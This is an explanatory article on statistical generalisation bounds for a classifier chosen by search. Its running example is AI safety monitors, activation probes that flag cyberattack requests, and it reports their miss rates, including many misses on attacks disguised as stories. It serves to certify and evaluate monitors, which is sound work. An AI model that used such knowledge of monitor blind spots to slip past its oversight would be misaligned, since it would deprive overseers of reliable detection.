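# Generalisation bounds for a classifier selected from many candidates by search

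## Why the best-scoring candidate is worse than its score

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how far a classifier's error rate on new cases can exceed its error rate on the labelled cases used to score it. Such a limit matters most when a developer has tried many classifiers on the same cases and kept the best. The winner's score is usually too good, because the developer chose it for its score and some of that score was luck. Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, traced overfitting and two other well-known failures of learning programs to the practice of keeping the highest-scoring of many items without adjusting for how many were scored.

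### Monitors and their two error rates

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into two classes. A safety monitor is a classifier that flags an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions as harmful or not. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on monitors that catch requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the monitors Google now runs on its Gemini models. Most of the monitors in the paper are activation probes, small classifiers that read the language model's internal numerical state while it processes a prompt. The probe computes a score, and the monitor flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Changing the threshold changes the errors, so a monitor with a different threshold is statistically a different classifier. A candidate is therefore one classifier that a search could return, with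 its prompt, weights and threshold all fixed.

A monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful cases it does not flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Combining the two into one error rate can hide a high miss rate. If 2,000 of 100,000 transcripts are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is wrong on only 2% of the transcripts but misses every harmful one. One kind of error can also do much more damage than the other. In a fire-alarm example from Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a missed fire destroys a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, while a false alarm leads to a fire brigade visit that costs 2,000 kroner. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments had a weighted test error of 2.64%, but the weights counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. The same probe missed 8.58% of short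 attack prompts and 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

The sample size that matters for the miss rate is therefore the number of harmful cases, which is 2,000 in the example of 100,000 transcripts. The other 98,000 are useful only for estimating the false-alarm rate.

The observed error of a candidate is its error rate on the labelled sample. Its true error is its error rate over the whole distribution the sample came from, which nobody can observe directly. Independent sampling connects the two, meaning that each case comes from the same distribution and no case influences which others turn up. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this the only unverifiable assumption in his theory, and there is some reason to doubt it in practice. If 50 testers write 40 harmful transcripts each, and every tester has favourite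 tricks, the 2,000 transcripts probably carry less information than 2,000 independent ones would.

### The limit for one candidate fixed in advance

Suppose a developer scores 10,000 candidate monitors on 2,000 harmful transcripts and keeps the one with the fewest misses. The winner misses 20, so its observed miss rate is 1%. The developer wants a 95% confidence upper limit on its true miss rate.

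Had there been only one candidate, chosen before anyone looked at the transcripts, the answer would be a piece of classical statistics. Each transcript then works like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "miss" with probability p, the true miss rate. The number of misses X in n independent transcripts follows the binomial distribution, so the chance of seeing k misses or fewer is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

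where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i transcripts the monitor misses. This chance shrinks steadily as p grows: the worse the monitor, the harder it is to get away with only k misses. Clopper and Pearson proposed in 1934 to take as the upper limit the value of p at which the chance has fallen to δ, the risk of error that one is willing to accept. For 95% confidence δ is 0.05.

With k = 20 and n = 2,000, the limit is about 1.45%. As a check, a monitor with a true miss rate of 1.45% would miss 29 of 2,000 transcripts on average, and 20 or fewer in about one sample in twenty. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, shows that the limit is the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, so there is no need to solve the equation by trial and error.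 The statistical package R computes it as qbeta(0.95, 21, 1980).

For any true miss rate, the limit falls below it only if the count of misses lands in the lowest part of its distribution, which has a total probability of at most δ. Langford describes the result as essentially perfectly tight. Looser formulas can be calculated without a computer, and the most common one adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed error. For 20 misses in 2,000, that gives 3.7%, more than twice the exact limit, because the formula does not account for rare errors varying less from sample to sample than common ones. Treating the count as if it followed a bell curve can instead give a limit that is too low. With zero observed errors, it produces an interval of zero width, which implies that the true error rate is exactly zero.

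The case of zero errors has a simple answer. A monitor with true miss rate p gets through n harmful transcripts without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No misses in 2,000 harmful transcripts gives a limit of 0.15%, and a developer who wants to certify a miss rate of 0.1% needs 3,000 harmful transcripts and, as Scholz puts it, must "hope for the best", since a single miss spoils the result. No amount of cleverness in the analysis gets around this: 500 harmful transcripts cannot support a 95% limit much below 0.6%, even for a flawless monitor.

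### What goes wrong after a search

The developer did not have one candidate, of course, but 10,000. Why should that matter, if the winner really did miss only 20 transcripts?

Suppose that all 10,000 candidates have a true miss rate of exactly 2%, and that each candidate's misses are independent of the others'. Each candidate then misses 40 of the 2,000 transcripts on average, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 6.3, so most candidates miss between 28 and 52. The binomial probability that a given candidate misses 18 or fewer is about 0.007%, or 1 in 14,000. Among 10,000 candidates, the expected number with 18 or fewer misses is 10,000 × 0.000071, or about 0.7, and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000071)^10,000, or about 51%. The best-scoring candidate therefore typically has about 18 misses by chance, an observed miss rate of 0.9%, although its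 true miss rate is 2%.

| Misses out of 2,000 | Chance for one candidate with a true miss rate of 2% | Expected number among 10,000 | Chance that the winner does this well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 or fewer | 4.2% | 417 | nearly 100% |
| 20 or fewer | 0.033% | 3.3 | 96% |
| 18 or fewer | 0.0071% | 0.7 | 51% |
| 16 or fewer | 0.0012% | 0.1 | 11% |

The developer's winner, with 20 misses, is if anything slightly worse than expected by this standard, since luck alone would produce a winner at least as good in 96 of 100 such searches. Its score is therefore no evidence that its true miss rate is below 2%, and the 1.45% limit is not justified.

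As the first row of the table shows, any candidate with 29 misses or fewer receives a 95% limit below 2%, which is false in this pool. This happens to 4.2% of the candidates, within the 5% that the method allows, so the method works for each candidate on its own. Across the pool, however, it produces about 417 false limits, all for the candidates with the fewest misses. A search for the lowest count almost always selects one of these candidates, so the selected candidate's limit is almost always false.

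Seldin explains the same thing without numbers. If a candidate is fixed in advance, swapping a sampled transcript for a new one leaves the candidate unchanged, so the sampled transcripts are no different from new ones. After a search, the same swap can change which candidate wins, because the winner is tailored to the particular transcripts in the sample. His most extreme example is a rule that predicts from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. If the search can choose any table of answers, it will find one that fits the observed students perfectly. If those are half of all students, its answers for the rest are no better than guesses, and its true error is 25%.

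Optimism is the selected candidate's true error minus its observed error on the sample used to select it. In the pool of mediocre monitors, a winner with 18 misses has an optimism of 2% − 0.9% = 1.1 percentage points.

Optimism grows fairly slowly with the size of the search. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model scores as true quality plus bell-shaped noise. If the candidates are equally good and their errors independent, the best of 4 scores about 1.03 standard deviations of the noise above its true quality, the best of 16 about 1.77, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. For the mediocre monitors, this model slightly overstates the optimism, predicting a winner with 16 misses rather than 18, because a binomial count with a low mean has a shorter tail on the low side than a bell curve. Most of the optimism arises early in the search, so even a developer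 who compares only a few dozen prompts should expect the winner's score to be inflated.

Searching can still be useful. When candidates truly differ, part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real, although the developer sees only the total lead. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share is s² / (s² + e²), where s is the spread of the candidates' true quality and e is the spread of the noise that affects each candidate separately. In the running example, sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. If the true miss rates were spread just as widely, we should expect half of the winner's lead to vanish on new transcripts.

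The pool of unrelated, equally bad candidates is also close to a worst case. Langford uses a pool of independent classifiers with equal error rates to prove that the standard correction for the number of candidates cannot be much improved without further information about the problem. He also points out the opposite extreme, in which all the classifiers are identical, so choosing among them has no effect and the single-candidate limit is correct. Real pools lie somewhere between. Ten thousand rewordings of one prompt, for example, will tend to miss the same transcripts. Much of the theory consists of ways to measure where a pool lies between these extremes.

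### What a certificate means

A certificate is an upper limit on the true error that holds with a stated probability, 1 − δ, under stated assumptions. It is easy to misread what the probability refers to. The true miss rate of a given monitor is not random; it is a fixed, unknown number. What is random is the draw of the sample. For a candidate h fixed in advance, the binomial limit U satisfies

P( true error of h ≤ U ) ≥ 1 − δ.

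After a search, the developer needs a different statement:

P( true error of the candidate that the search returns ≤ U ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In the second line, the sample determines both which candidate the search returns and the limit. The probability applies to the whole procedure of drawing 2,000 harmful transcripts, running the search, keeping the winner and computing the limit. If many developers did this, each with a new sample, at least 95% of them should get a limit at or above the true miss rate of their own winner. For any particular sample, the limit is either right or wrong, and the developer cannot tell which.

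Scholz notes that a single certificate therefore carries two risks. One is the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that the classifier will fail to catch. The other is δ, the risk that the sample was unrepresentative and the stated limit on the miss rate is too low. Reducing δ raises that limit. For one candidate fixed in advance, 20 misses in 2,000 harmful cases give a limit of 1.45% at 95% confidence and about 1.65% at 99%. Scholz knew of no research on how to balance the two risks.

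"The whole procedure" includes steps that developers may not think of as searching. Suppose someone picks the best monitor on one set of labelled cases, tries it on a second set, the test set, and dislikes the result. They then build a different kind of monitor and keep it because it did better on the test set. The test set has now guided the choice, so the score on it is biased as well. Seldin insists that what matters is how the data were used, not what they are called. Cases that guided the search form the selection sample, and cases that played no part in it form a fresh sample. The developer can get a valid limit on the winner's error either by correcting for the number of candidates or by scoring the winner on a fresh sample. Even then, the limit applies only to cases from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and cases in deployment may come from a different one.

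### Proofs, measurements and experiments

A proof applies most widely because, if its assumptions hold, it covers every distribution of cases, including ones that nobody has examined. It must therefore allow for the worst distribution, so the resulting limit on the error rate can be vacuous, meaning valid but too high to be useful, such as 100%. Langford wrote in 2005 that only a small fraction of the many bounds computed from training data had proved useful on real problems.

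Measurements on real data show how large optimism tends to be. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) split the tasks of 14 language-model benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, 200 times per benchmark. The top-ranked model's score was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. Published leaderboards are probably less distorted, because a whole benchmark is less noisy than half of one. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored better. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 points when the selection sample had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These figures cannot guarantee how large the optimism will be in another search, which may have more candidates, fewer cases or worse luck.

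Experiments with safety monitors come closest to the developer's situation, but they are harder to interpret. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points, kept the one with the lowest error on validation data, and scored it on separate test data. This lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average compared with the median starting point, though the median improvement was only 0.3, so the search did find some real improvement. But they deliberately drew the test data from different distributions than the validation data, including very long prompts and disguised attacks. If a probe does worse on the test data than on the validation data, the two error rates alone cannot show how much of the difference is due to optimism and how much to the change in the kind of case.

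## Counting the candidates or keeping a fresh sample

To correct the 1.45% limit for a search over 10,000 candidates, the developer can allow a much smaller risk that each candidate's limit is wrong, so that the risks still add up to no more than 5%. Alternatively, the developer can hold back some transcripts during the search and test only the winner on them.

### The union bound

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 can fall from its expected value. For a candidate h fixed in advance and any gap ε > 0,

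P( true error of h ≥ observed error of h + ε ) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), the formula for the 3.7% limit for a single candidate.

Now suppose there are N candidates, all fixed before anyone sees the transcripts. Seldin first allows each candidate a failure probability of only δ/N, which widens its gap to √(ln(N/δ) / 2n). He then applies the union bound, the rule that the chance of any of several failures is at most the sum of their separate chances:

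P( some candidate's true error ≥ its observed error + √(ln(N/δ) / 2n) ) ≤ N · (δ/N) = δ.

So with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds for all N candidates at once, and therefore for the winner, whatever rule the developer used to choose it. The proof requires the transcripts to be independent of each other, but not the candidates' errors.

In the running example, ln(10,000 / 0.05) is about 12.2, and √(12.2 / 4,000) is about 5.5 percentage points. Adding this to the winner's observed miss rate of 1% gives an upper limit of about 6.5% on its true miss rate.

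### Why the exact tail matters

Most of that 6.5% comes from Hoeffding's inequality rather than from the search. The union bound works with any single-candidate limit, and Langford combines it with the exact binomial limit. The developer computes the same limit as before, but at level δ/N = 0.000005 instead of 0.05. The result is about 2.4%, the true miss rate at which a monitor would miss 20 or fewer of 2,000 transcripts only once in 200,000 samples. In R, it is qbeta(1 − 0.05/10000, 21, 1980).

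In the pool of 10,000 mediocre monitors, each with a true miss rate of 2%, the corrected limit falls below 2% only for a monitor that misses 15 transcripts or fewer. The chance that at least one monitor does so is about 4.5%, just under the 5% allowed. The correction has little slack in general, since in Langford's pools of independent classifiers the corrected limit fails with probability at least δ − δ², which is 4.75% when δ is 5%. For candidates that resemble each other, the correction is stricter than necessary because their limits tend to fail on the same samples.

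Why is Hoeffding's version so much worse? It uses only the fact that each value lies between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for an error rate of 50%, where counts vary most. With 2,000 transcripts, the observed error of a candidate that is wrong half the time has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. At a true error of 1%, the standard deviation is 0.22 points. A looser formula that Langford gives for the binomial limit makes the dependence visible. Writing q for the observed error and substituting δ/N for δ, it reads

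true error ≤ q + √(2q · ln(N/δ) / n) + 2 ln(N/δ) / n.

This gives 3.3% in the running example. The square-root term shrinks with the observed error and vanishes when there are no errors, leaving a term that falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. With no misses in 2,000 transcripts, the exact limit for the best of 10,000 is 0.61%, while Hoeffding's is 5.5%. If the winner had missed half the transcripts, the two limits would differ by less than a percentage point. The choice of formula therefore matters most at low miss rates, the only rates at which safety monitors are useful.

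### What a larger search costs

If the winner has no misses at all, the exact limit is the value of p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = δ/N. The number of harmful cases needed to certify a miss rate p is therefore

n ≈ ln(N/δ) / p.

| Candidates | Hoeffding limit, 20 misses in 2,000 | Exact limit, 20 misses in 2,000 | Harmful cases needed to certify 0.1% with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 1.45% | 3,000 |
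| 100 | 5.4% | 1.96% | 7,600 |
| 10,000 | 6.5% | 2.37% | 12,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.5% | 2.73% | 16,800 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds about 2,300 harmful cases to the last column. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 6.1 million cases for the best of 10,000 candidates, even with no misses.

The limit depends on N only through its logarithm, so a developer who is unsure how many candidates there were can use a high estimate without raising the limit much. Suppose the search tried each of the 10,000 monitors at 100 thresholds. Counting all 1,000,000 candidates raises the limit from 2.37% to 2.73%. Leaving out the discarded thresholds would lower it by about a third of a percentage point but make the certificate invalid, because N has to count everything the search could have returned, even early versions that scored badly.

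When the number of candidates grows exponentially with the sample size, its logarithm grows in proportion to the sample size, so more data no longer shrinks the Hoeffding gap towards zero. In Seldin's example of predicting birthdays from student numbers, there are 2²ⁿ possible tables of answers for 2n students. The gap is then at least √(ln 2), or about 0.83, however many students the developer observes, so the bound is useless.

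### Unequal shares of the risk

Nothing in the proof requires every candidate to receive the same share of δ. In the Occam's razor bound, the developer assigns each candidate h a weight π(h) ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Candidate h may then fail with probability π(h)δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

true error of h ≤ observed error of h + √( ln(1 / (π(h)δ)) / 2n ).

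Setting every weight to 1/N gives the earlier bound. The exact version again replaces the square root with the binomial limit, now at level π(h)δ. Learn then Test, a calibration method that treats candidate settings as hypotheses to test, can divide δ among them in the same way.

When the pool is large, giving a few candidates a larger share of δ raises the limit for the others only slightly. Suppose the developer has ten hand-written monitors that seem promising and 9,990 machine-generated variations, and gives half of δ to the ten and half to the rest. If the selected monitor has 20 misses, its limit is 1.80% if it is one of the ten and 2.42% if it is one of the rest. Equal shares would have given 2.37% in either case.

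The developer must fix the weights before seeing the data. Otherwise they could give all of δ to whichever monitor won, which would bring back the invalid limit of 1.45%. If the weights turn out to favour the wrong candidates, the winner's limit is higher but still valid.

Unequal weights also allow infinitely many candidates. Langford writes each classifier in a language where every description marks its own end, and gives a classifier whose description takes b bits a weight of 2⁻ᵇ. The limit is then lower for classifiers with shorter descriptions, which is where the name comes from. For monitors defined by a written prompt, the limit can be high. A 100-bit description covers about twenty letters at five bits each, and its limit would be about 3.6% even with no misses in 2,000 transcripts. A developer who can list 10,000 prompts in advance gets a much lower limit by counting them.

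### Testing only the winner

The alternative is to search on 1,500 of the harmful transcripts and test the winner on the other 500. Because the search doesn't use those 500, the winner is fixed before the test, and the ordinary binomial limit applies at the full 5% however many candidates were searched. Five misses among the 500 give a limit of about 2.1%, and ten give about 3.4%.

Compared with the 2.37% from counting, the fresh sample gives the lower limit if the winner misses six or fewer of the 500, and the higher one if it misses seven or more. Which of these happens depends on how much of the winner's score was luck:

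| Winner's true miss rate | Expected misses among 500 | Chance of six or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 76% |
| 1.5% | 7.5 | 38% |
| 2% | 10 | 13% |

If the winner is nearly as good as its score, the fresh sample will usually give a lower limit than counting. If the score was mostly luck, the winner will usually do worse on the fresh sample, and the limit will be higher than counting would have given. Computing both limits and reporting the lower one is another selection, so the developer has to choose the method beforehand or divide δ between the two.

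The size of the search matters as well. For the best of 100 candidates, counting gives 1.96%, which already beats five misses in 500. The comparison is simplest when there are no misses anywhere. The limits are then about ln(1/δ)/m for m fresh cases and ln(N/δ)/n for counting on all n, so the fresh sample wins if

m/n > ln(1/δ) / ln(N/δ).

At 95% confidence, a fresh sample gives a tighter bound than counting the candidates if it contains more than about 39% of the data for 100 candidates, 25% for 10,000 and 18% for a million. If nobody can list or weight the candidates in advance, a fresh sample may be the only one of the two methods available.

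Holding cases back makes the search less reliable, and the limits do not measure this loss. A search on 1,500 transcripts has about 15% more sampling noise in its scores than one on 2,000, so it is a little more likely to return a worse monitor. The loss could be much greater if the developer also trains the candidates on the cases used for the search. Langford points out that for some learning problems, training on the withheld examples would have reduced the true error from 50% to zero. He also compared a holdout bound, using 20% of the data as the holdout, with the Occam's razor bound, using all of the data, on a set of standard classification problems. The Occam's razor bound sometimes gave the lower limit on the smaller data sets.

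### Looking at the fresh sample twice

Suppose the winner does badly on the 500 fresh transcripts, so the developer tries the runner-up on them and reports whichever limit is lower. Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 10%, and the developer can claim only 90% confidence. Had they planned to test two monitors from the start, they could have allowed each limit a 2.5% chance of being too low, and five misses would have given a limit of 2.3% instead of 2.1%. With five finalists, the limit would be 2.6%. The higher limit may be worth accepting, since the developer can then also use the fresh transcripts to choose among the finalists.

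Dividing δ works here because the developer named the finalists before opening the fresh sample. It does not work for a monitor built in response to that sample. If the developer reads the five missed transcripts and adds a rule that flags those exact texts, the new monitor has no misses among the 500, which would suggest a limit of 0.6%, but its true miss rate has hardly changed. Real revisions are less crude, but they can also lower the measured miss rate by more than the true one. The developer then needs new transcripts, or a correction that covers every revision the fresh sample could have led to.

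### Adjusting the interval for the winner alone

Counting the candidates loosens the bound as their number grows, and keeping a fresh sample leaves fewer cases for the search. Post-selection inference is meant to avoid both problems. It uses all the data for search and evaluation, then adjusts the chosen classifier's confidence interval to account for the selection.

A simple version for monitors with independent misses works as follows. Suppose the winner missed 20 of the 2,000 transcripts and the runner-up missed 25. Given the other scores, the winner could have won outright only with 24 misses or fewer. The developer therefore replaces the binomial probability of 20 or fewer misses with

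P( X ≤ 20 | X ≤ 24 ) = P( X ≤ 20 ) / P( X ≤ 24 ),

and finds the true miss rate at which this ratio falls to 5%. The result is about 2.3%, slightly below the limit from counting. The further behind the runner-up is, the closer the limit comes to the uncorrected 1.45%. But suppose the runner-up missed 21. The winner could then have won outright only with 20 or fewer, so the ratio is 1 for every true miss rate and the limit is 100%. In a pool of 10,000 similar monitors, a near-tie at the top is what one should expect.

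The method offers a stronger guarantee in return. The certificate defined earlier is valid on average over all the winners that a search might return. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, argue for a conditional guarantee, which has to hold separately for each possible winner:

P( true error of h ≤ U | the search returns h ) ≥ 1 − δ, for every candidate h.

Conditional validity implies validity on average, because averaging the conditional guarantee over the possible winners gives the ordinary one. Validity on average does not imply conditional validity, as the union bound shows. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which one candidate has a true value of 4, all the others have a true value of 0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. They computed 90% intervals using the union bound correction, which statisticians call the Bonferroni correction.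 The winner's interval contained its true value in 98.3% of all simulations, in 100% of those where the best candidate won, and in 81.1% of those where another candidate won. They write that the analyst is "wrong twice" when the interval misses after another candidate wins, having picked an inferior candidate and also overestimated it.

This pattern is a concern for safety monitors because the 5% of searches in which a certificate is allowed to fail may be concentrated among those that returned a mediocre monitor with a lucky score. Whether that makes the certificate inadequate depends on what it is for. A company that certifies many monitors may care mainly about how often its certificates are false overall. Someone deciding whether to rely on one monitor has more reason to want the conditional guarantee, though Neufeld and colleagues concede that this guarantee can be so demanding that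 the result is too imprecise to be useful.

Near-ties are the main obstacle, and Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, deal with them by making the selection slightly random. Each candidate's chance of selection rises exponentially with its score, so the procedure usually picks a top scorer but sometimes picks one just behind. This removes the sharp cut-off that causes trouble in a near-tie, and the analyst can use the exact selection probabilities to calculate the correction. The user sets a limit on how much the randomness may lower the selected candidate's score on average. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, the standard conditional method gave intervals 70.3% longer than theirs when the leading candidates were close together, and 18.5% longer when they were well separated. Splitting the data in half gave intervals of similar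 length to theirs but selected noticeably worse candidates.

This is promising for choosing monitors, but it does not yet provide a certificate. For yes-or-no outcomes, Bakshi and colleagues prove validity only in the limit of large samples, and large-sample approximations are least reliable when errors are rare. Each treatment in their simulations also had its own group of subjects, whereas the 10,000 monitors are all tested on the same transcripts.

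Other work from 2026 aims at a better estimate of the winner's performance, which is an easier task than guaranteeing a limit. Xu and colleagues correct leaderboard scores by repeatedly resampling the benchmark. The correction reduces the inflation, but models that are nearly tied remain hard to rank. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate two errors that such corrections can target. In terms of miss rates, their identity is

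optimism = (winner's true rate − best candidate's true rate) + (best candidate's true rate − winner's observed rate).

The first bracket is what the developer loses by deploying the wrong monitor, and the second is how much the winning score overstates the performance of the pool as a whole. In their simulations, no correction was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting selects on one part of the data, estimates on another and then swaps the parts. It estimated the selected option's performance with the least bias when the options were similar, but the uncorrected score did best when they differed widely.

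The comparison of 2.1% with 2.37% leaves out an advantage of the fresh sample that matters for a certificate, which needs a limit that holds at the actual sample size. Once the search on the 1,500 transcripts is over, the winner is fixed, so the binomial limit from the other 500 is valid whichever monitor won. The conditional guarantee therefore holds exactly, even when the runner-up was only one miss behind.

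## Rademacher complexity as a measure of how well candidates fit noise

The union bound ignores how similar the candidates are and requires the developer to list or weight them in advance. Rademacher complexity replaces the number of candidates with a measure of how closely, on average, the best-fitting candidate in a pool can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the sample points. A pool that can match random signs can also match chance patterns in a particular sample, so the score of the candidate selected from it is less trustworthy.

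Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, motivate the measure with a thought experiment. A developer splits the labelled sample at random into two halves and compares a candidate's error rates on them. For one fixed candidate, the difference is due to chance and averages zero. But if the developer searches the whole pool for the candidate with the largest difference, that difference will usually be positive, and it will tend to be larger if the candidates make different mistakes. The comparison can be written as a sum of the candidate's errors, with a plus sign for cases in one half and a minus sign for cases in the other.

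### The definition, worked by hand

Let e(h, i) be 1 if candidate h misses transcript i and 0 if it catches it. Toss a fair coin for each transcript to give it a sign σᵢ of +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the pool is

R̂ = average over all sign patterns of [ max over h of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ · e(h, i) ].

The sum is high for a candidate that misses the transcripts marked + and catches those marked −. The expected Rademacher complexity, R, is the average of R̂ over all samples of n transcripts.

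Take four transcripts and two candidates. Candidate A misses transcripts 1 and 2, and candidate B misses 1 and 3. Neither misses transcript 4, so its sign makes no difference, and eight equally likely patterns remain:

| Signs on transcripts 1, 2, 3 | Sum for A | Sum for B | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| + + − | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| + − + | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| + − − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| − + + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
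| − + − | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| − − + | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| − − − | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The last column averages 0.5, and dividing by n = 4 gives R̂ = 0.125. Either candidate alone would have a complexity of zero, because its sum averages zero. The complexity comes entirely from choosing the candidate with the larger sum for each set of signs. Switching candidates gains nothing on transcript 1, because both miss it. If B missed transcripts 3 and 4 instead, the two would share no misses and the complexity would be 0.1875. Adding an exact copy of A would not change the complexity.

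The other extreme is a pool containing every possible pattern of misses, like the tables of birthday answers in Seldin's example. Some candidate in this pool misses exactly the transcripts marked +, so the largest sum is the number of plus signs, which averages n/2, and R̂ is 1/2. The bound adds twice the complexity to the observed error, so for this pool it is at least 1 and therefore vacuous.

In *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, Koltchinskii introduced the idea of computing this quantity from the data and used it as a penalty for choosing between classes of classifiers. The standard penalties at the time relied on the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a class can label in every possible way. Koltchinskii described them as conservative upper bounds on his own penalty. Mathematicians had long used random signs in proofs, as Koltchinskii and Panchenko note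 in *Rademacher Processes and Bounding the Risk of Function Learning*. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, proved error bounds using a version that a developer can compute by relabelling the data. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, worked out how the complexity of a class follows from that of simpler classes. Their definition includes an extra factor of 2 and an absolute value, so constants in the literature do not always match.

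### Proving the bound

Write G for the largest gap between true and observed error anywhere in the pool:

G = max over h of ( true error of h − observed error of h ).

The winner's optimism is at most G, whichever candidate wins. The proof first shows that G rarely exceeds its average by much. It then puts an upper bound on that average and replaces the unknown part of the bound with a quantity the developer can calculate.

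McDiarmid's inequality takes care of the fluctuations. It applies to any function f of independent data points. If replacing the i-th point can never change f by more than cᵢ, then

P( f ≥ average of f + t ) ≤ e^( −2t² / Σcᵢ² ).

Replacing one transcript changes each candidate's observed error, and therefore G, by at most 1/n. The sum of the squares is then n · (1/n²) = 1/n, and the right-hand side becomes e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, G exceeds its average by less than √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), which is 2.7 percentage points in the running example. For a single candidate the average of G is zero and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's inequality, so searching over many candidates loosens the bound only by raising this average.

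To limit the average, imagine a second sample of n transcripts from the same distribution. Nobody has to collect it, and textbooks call it a ghost sample. Let e′(h, i) record the misses on it. A candidate's true error is its average error rate on the ghost sample, so

average of G ≤ average of [ max over h of (1/n) · Σ ( e′(h, i) − e(h, i) ) ].

This is an inequality because, on the right, the best candidate may differ from one ghost sample to the next. Now swap the i-th transcript of the real sample with the i-th of the ghost sample. Both come from the same distribution, so the swap leaves the average as it was, but it reverses the sign of the i-th difference. Deciding each swap by a coin toss therefore puts a random sign in front of each difference:

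average of G ≤ average of [ max over h of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ · ( e′(h, i) − e(h, i) ) ].

Maximising the ghost part and the real part separately can only increase the total. Each part averages R, since reversing every random sign leaves the signs just as random. The average of G is therefore at most 2R. This argument, which Bartlett and colleagues credit to Giné and Zinn, is symmetrisation. Combined with McDiarmid's inequality, it gives the expected form of the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

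true error of h ≤ observed error of h + 2R + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

R is an average over samples from an unknown distribution, while the developer has only one sample. But R̂ also changes by at most 1/n when one transcript changes, so McDiarmid's inequality limits how far R can lie above R̂. Allowing each of the two uses of the inequality a failure probability of δ/2 gives the textbook form:

true error of h ≤ observed error of h + 2R̂ + 3 · √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

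One of the three square roots accounts for the fluctuation of G. The other two account for the error in R̂, which counts twice because the bound multiplies R̂ by 2.

### Massart's lemma and the running example

For a finite pool, the developer can limit R̂ without drawing any signs. Pellegrina (2021), in *Sharper convergence bounds of Monte Carlo Rademacher Averages through Self-Bounding functions*, describes this as the standard approach and attributes the lemma behind it to Massart (2000), in *Some applications of concentration inequalities to statistics*. Treat each candidate's values e(h, 1), …, e(h, n) as a vector, and let L be the greatest length among the N vectors, where the length is the square root of the sum of squares. Then

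average of [ max over h of Σ σᵢ · e(h, i) ] ≤ L · √(2 ln N).

For the proof, let M be the largest of the N sums under a given sign pattern, and let λ be any positive number. The exponential function curves upwards, so e^(λ · average of M) is at most the average of e^(λM). Since M is one of the N sums, e^(λM) is at most the total of e^(λ · sum) over all the candidates. For a single value a with a random sign, e^(λσa) averages (e^(λa) + e^(−λa)) / 2, which is at most e^(λ²a²/2). The signs are independent, so these averages multiply, and each candidate contributes at most e^(λ²L²/2). Hence

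e^(λ · average of M) ≤ N · e^(λ²L²/2), and so average of M ≤ ln(N)/λ + λL²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 ln N) / L, where it equals L · √(2 ln N).

A small trick halves the result for yes-or-no errors. Subtracting 1/2 from every error value changes all the sums by the same amount, and that amount averages zero, so the complexity stays the same. Every value is now +1/2 or −1/2, every vector has length √n / 2, and the lemma gives

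R̂ ≤ √( ln N / 2n ).

For 10,000 candidates and 2,000 transcripts, this bound is 4.8 percentage points. It holds for every sample, so it also holds for R, and the developer can use the expected form. The limit on the winner's miss rate is then 1% + 2 × 4.8% + 2.7%, about 13.3%. Counting the candidates gave limits of 6.5% with Hoeffding's inequality and 2.37% with the exact binomial limit.

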